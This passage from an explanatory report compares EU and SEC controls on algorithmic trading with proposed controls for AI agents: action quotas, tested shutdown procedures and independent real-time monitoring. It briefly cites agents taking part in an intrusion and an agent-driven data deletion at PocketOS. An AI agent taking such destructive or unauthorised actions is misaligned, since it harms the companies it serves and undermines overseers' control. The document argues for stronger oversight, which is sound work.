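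In the first case the SEC brought under the rule, Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). The penalty was small compared with the trading loss, so the risk of such a loss already gave Knight a much stronger financial reason to have working controls.

The EU's rules for investment firms do specify seconds. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets different times for different tasks.

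| Task | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Check an order against limits on price, value and volume | Before the order enters the market |
| Alert staff to unexpected trading by an algorithm | Within five seconds of the event |
| Act on the alert | As soon as possible |
| Cancel unexecuted orders in an emergency | Immediately |
| Raise an alert about possible market manipulation | By the start of the next trading day, or by its end if the process is partly manual |
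| Review and test the arrangements for shutting down | Every year |

The five-second limit applies only to the alert. The companion regulation for trading venues says that alerts should be as close to instantaneous as technically possible to be effective, but it doesn't specify how quickly people must respond. At Knight's average rate of almost 1,500 trades a second, an alert after five seconds would have come after about 7,400 trades. It would also have been of little use, because staff didn't know how to stop the program.

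The EU regulation also requires firms to limit how many times an algorithmic strategy can repeat before the system disables itself, and only a designated employee may switch it back on. Such a limit could have stopped Knight's server if the company had counted the repeated orders correctly.

### Where agents differ from trading software

A stock order is a standard message that names a security, a quantity and whether to buy or sell. Software can check it against a limit without knowing why the customer placed it. An agent's command may be free text, and whether it is harmful can depend on context. For example, an agent that emails a contract could be doing routine work or leaking the file, depending on whether the recipient is the company's lawyer or a competitor.

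Trading losses are also easier to measure. EU firms must be able to calculate their outstanding exposure in real time and can set a limit in euros. A copied customer database has no market price, and the company may not know for months whether anyone has misused it. One participant in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe said finance has "refined threat models to find indicators of harm", while other sectors are still working towards them.

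Trading rules allow time to detect harm that is hard to recognise. Manipulation can consist of orders that look ordinary individually, so investigators need to compare them with other trading. Under the EU regulation, firms have until the next trading day to raise an alert. The same difficulty is a reason to review AI agents' activity daily as well as using live alerts.

A company should base its time limit on the damage that an agent's next few actions could do, rather than copy the five-second limit. In the July intrusion, the agents took one recorded action every 22 seconds on average, so a five-second alert would usually have come before the next action. At PocketOS, the entire deletion took nine seconds, so the same alert would have left only four seconds to respond.

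Stopping an agent is also more complicated than stopping a trading algorithm. An EU trading firm must be able to identify the algorithm and the trader or client responsible for each order, and its emergency function cancels unexecuted orders. But agents may act through shared credentials or start other agents. Participants in NIST's May workshop warned that isolating one computer may not contain an agent that can reach several connected services.

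These differences shrink when an agent has only a few narrow tools. An agent that can only make payments produces requests with an amount and a recipient, much like stock orders, and most of the trading rules would work for it with little change. Those rules are a poor fit for an agent that can run any command on a company's servers.

### Trading rules that would work for agents

Limits that apply before an action are the easiest trading rules to adapt for AI agents. EU trading firms must set limits on the number and value of orders before they deploy an algorithm. A company could similarly limit an agent's refunds, deletions or outgoing emails, using the kind of quota described earlier, which resets only after a review. A named employee should do that review and give a reason for switching the agent back on. Otherwise, restarting the agent could become as automatic as approving its requests.

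A tested procedure for halting agents would be just as useful. EU firms test their shutdown arrangements every year. In ISACA's poll, only 12% of respondents had a documented and regularly tested process for AI systems. Yearly tests may be too infrequent for agents whose tools and permissions change every month, so repeating the test after major changes would be sensible. The EU regulation also requires firms to test their controls at twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. A company that has run at most 50 agents at once could similarly practise stopping 100.

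The third useful rule, from the EU, requires both the trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk function to monitor it in real time. The risk staff must not work under the trader and must be able to challenge them. Such independence might have helped at OpenAI, where staff investigated an alert in June and let the agents continue. Someone without a stake in finishing the test would have had to consider stopping it, though they might have made the same decision.

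This rule costs more to follow for agents, because an agent can work all 168 hours of the week, while the regular session on US stock exchanges lasts only 32.5. Covering every hour takes more than four full-time employees, even before counting holidays and illness. But EU firms have to monitor in real time only during the hours when they send orders. A small company could likewise suspend its agent's risky permissions whenever nobody is on duty, and let it do harmless work overnight.
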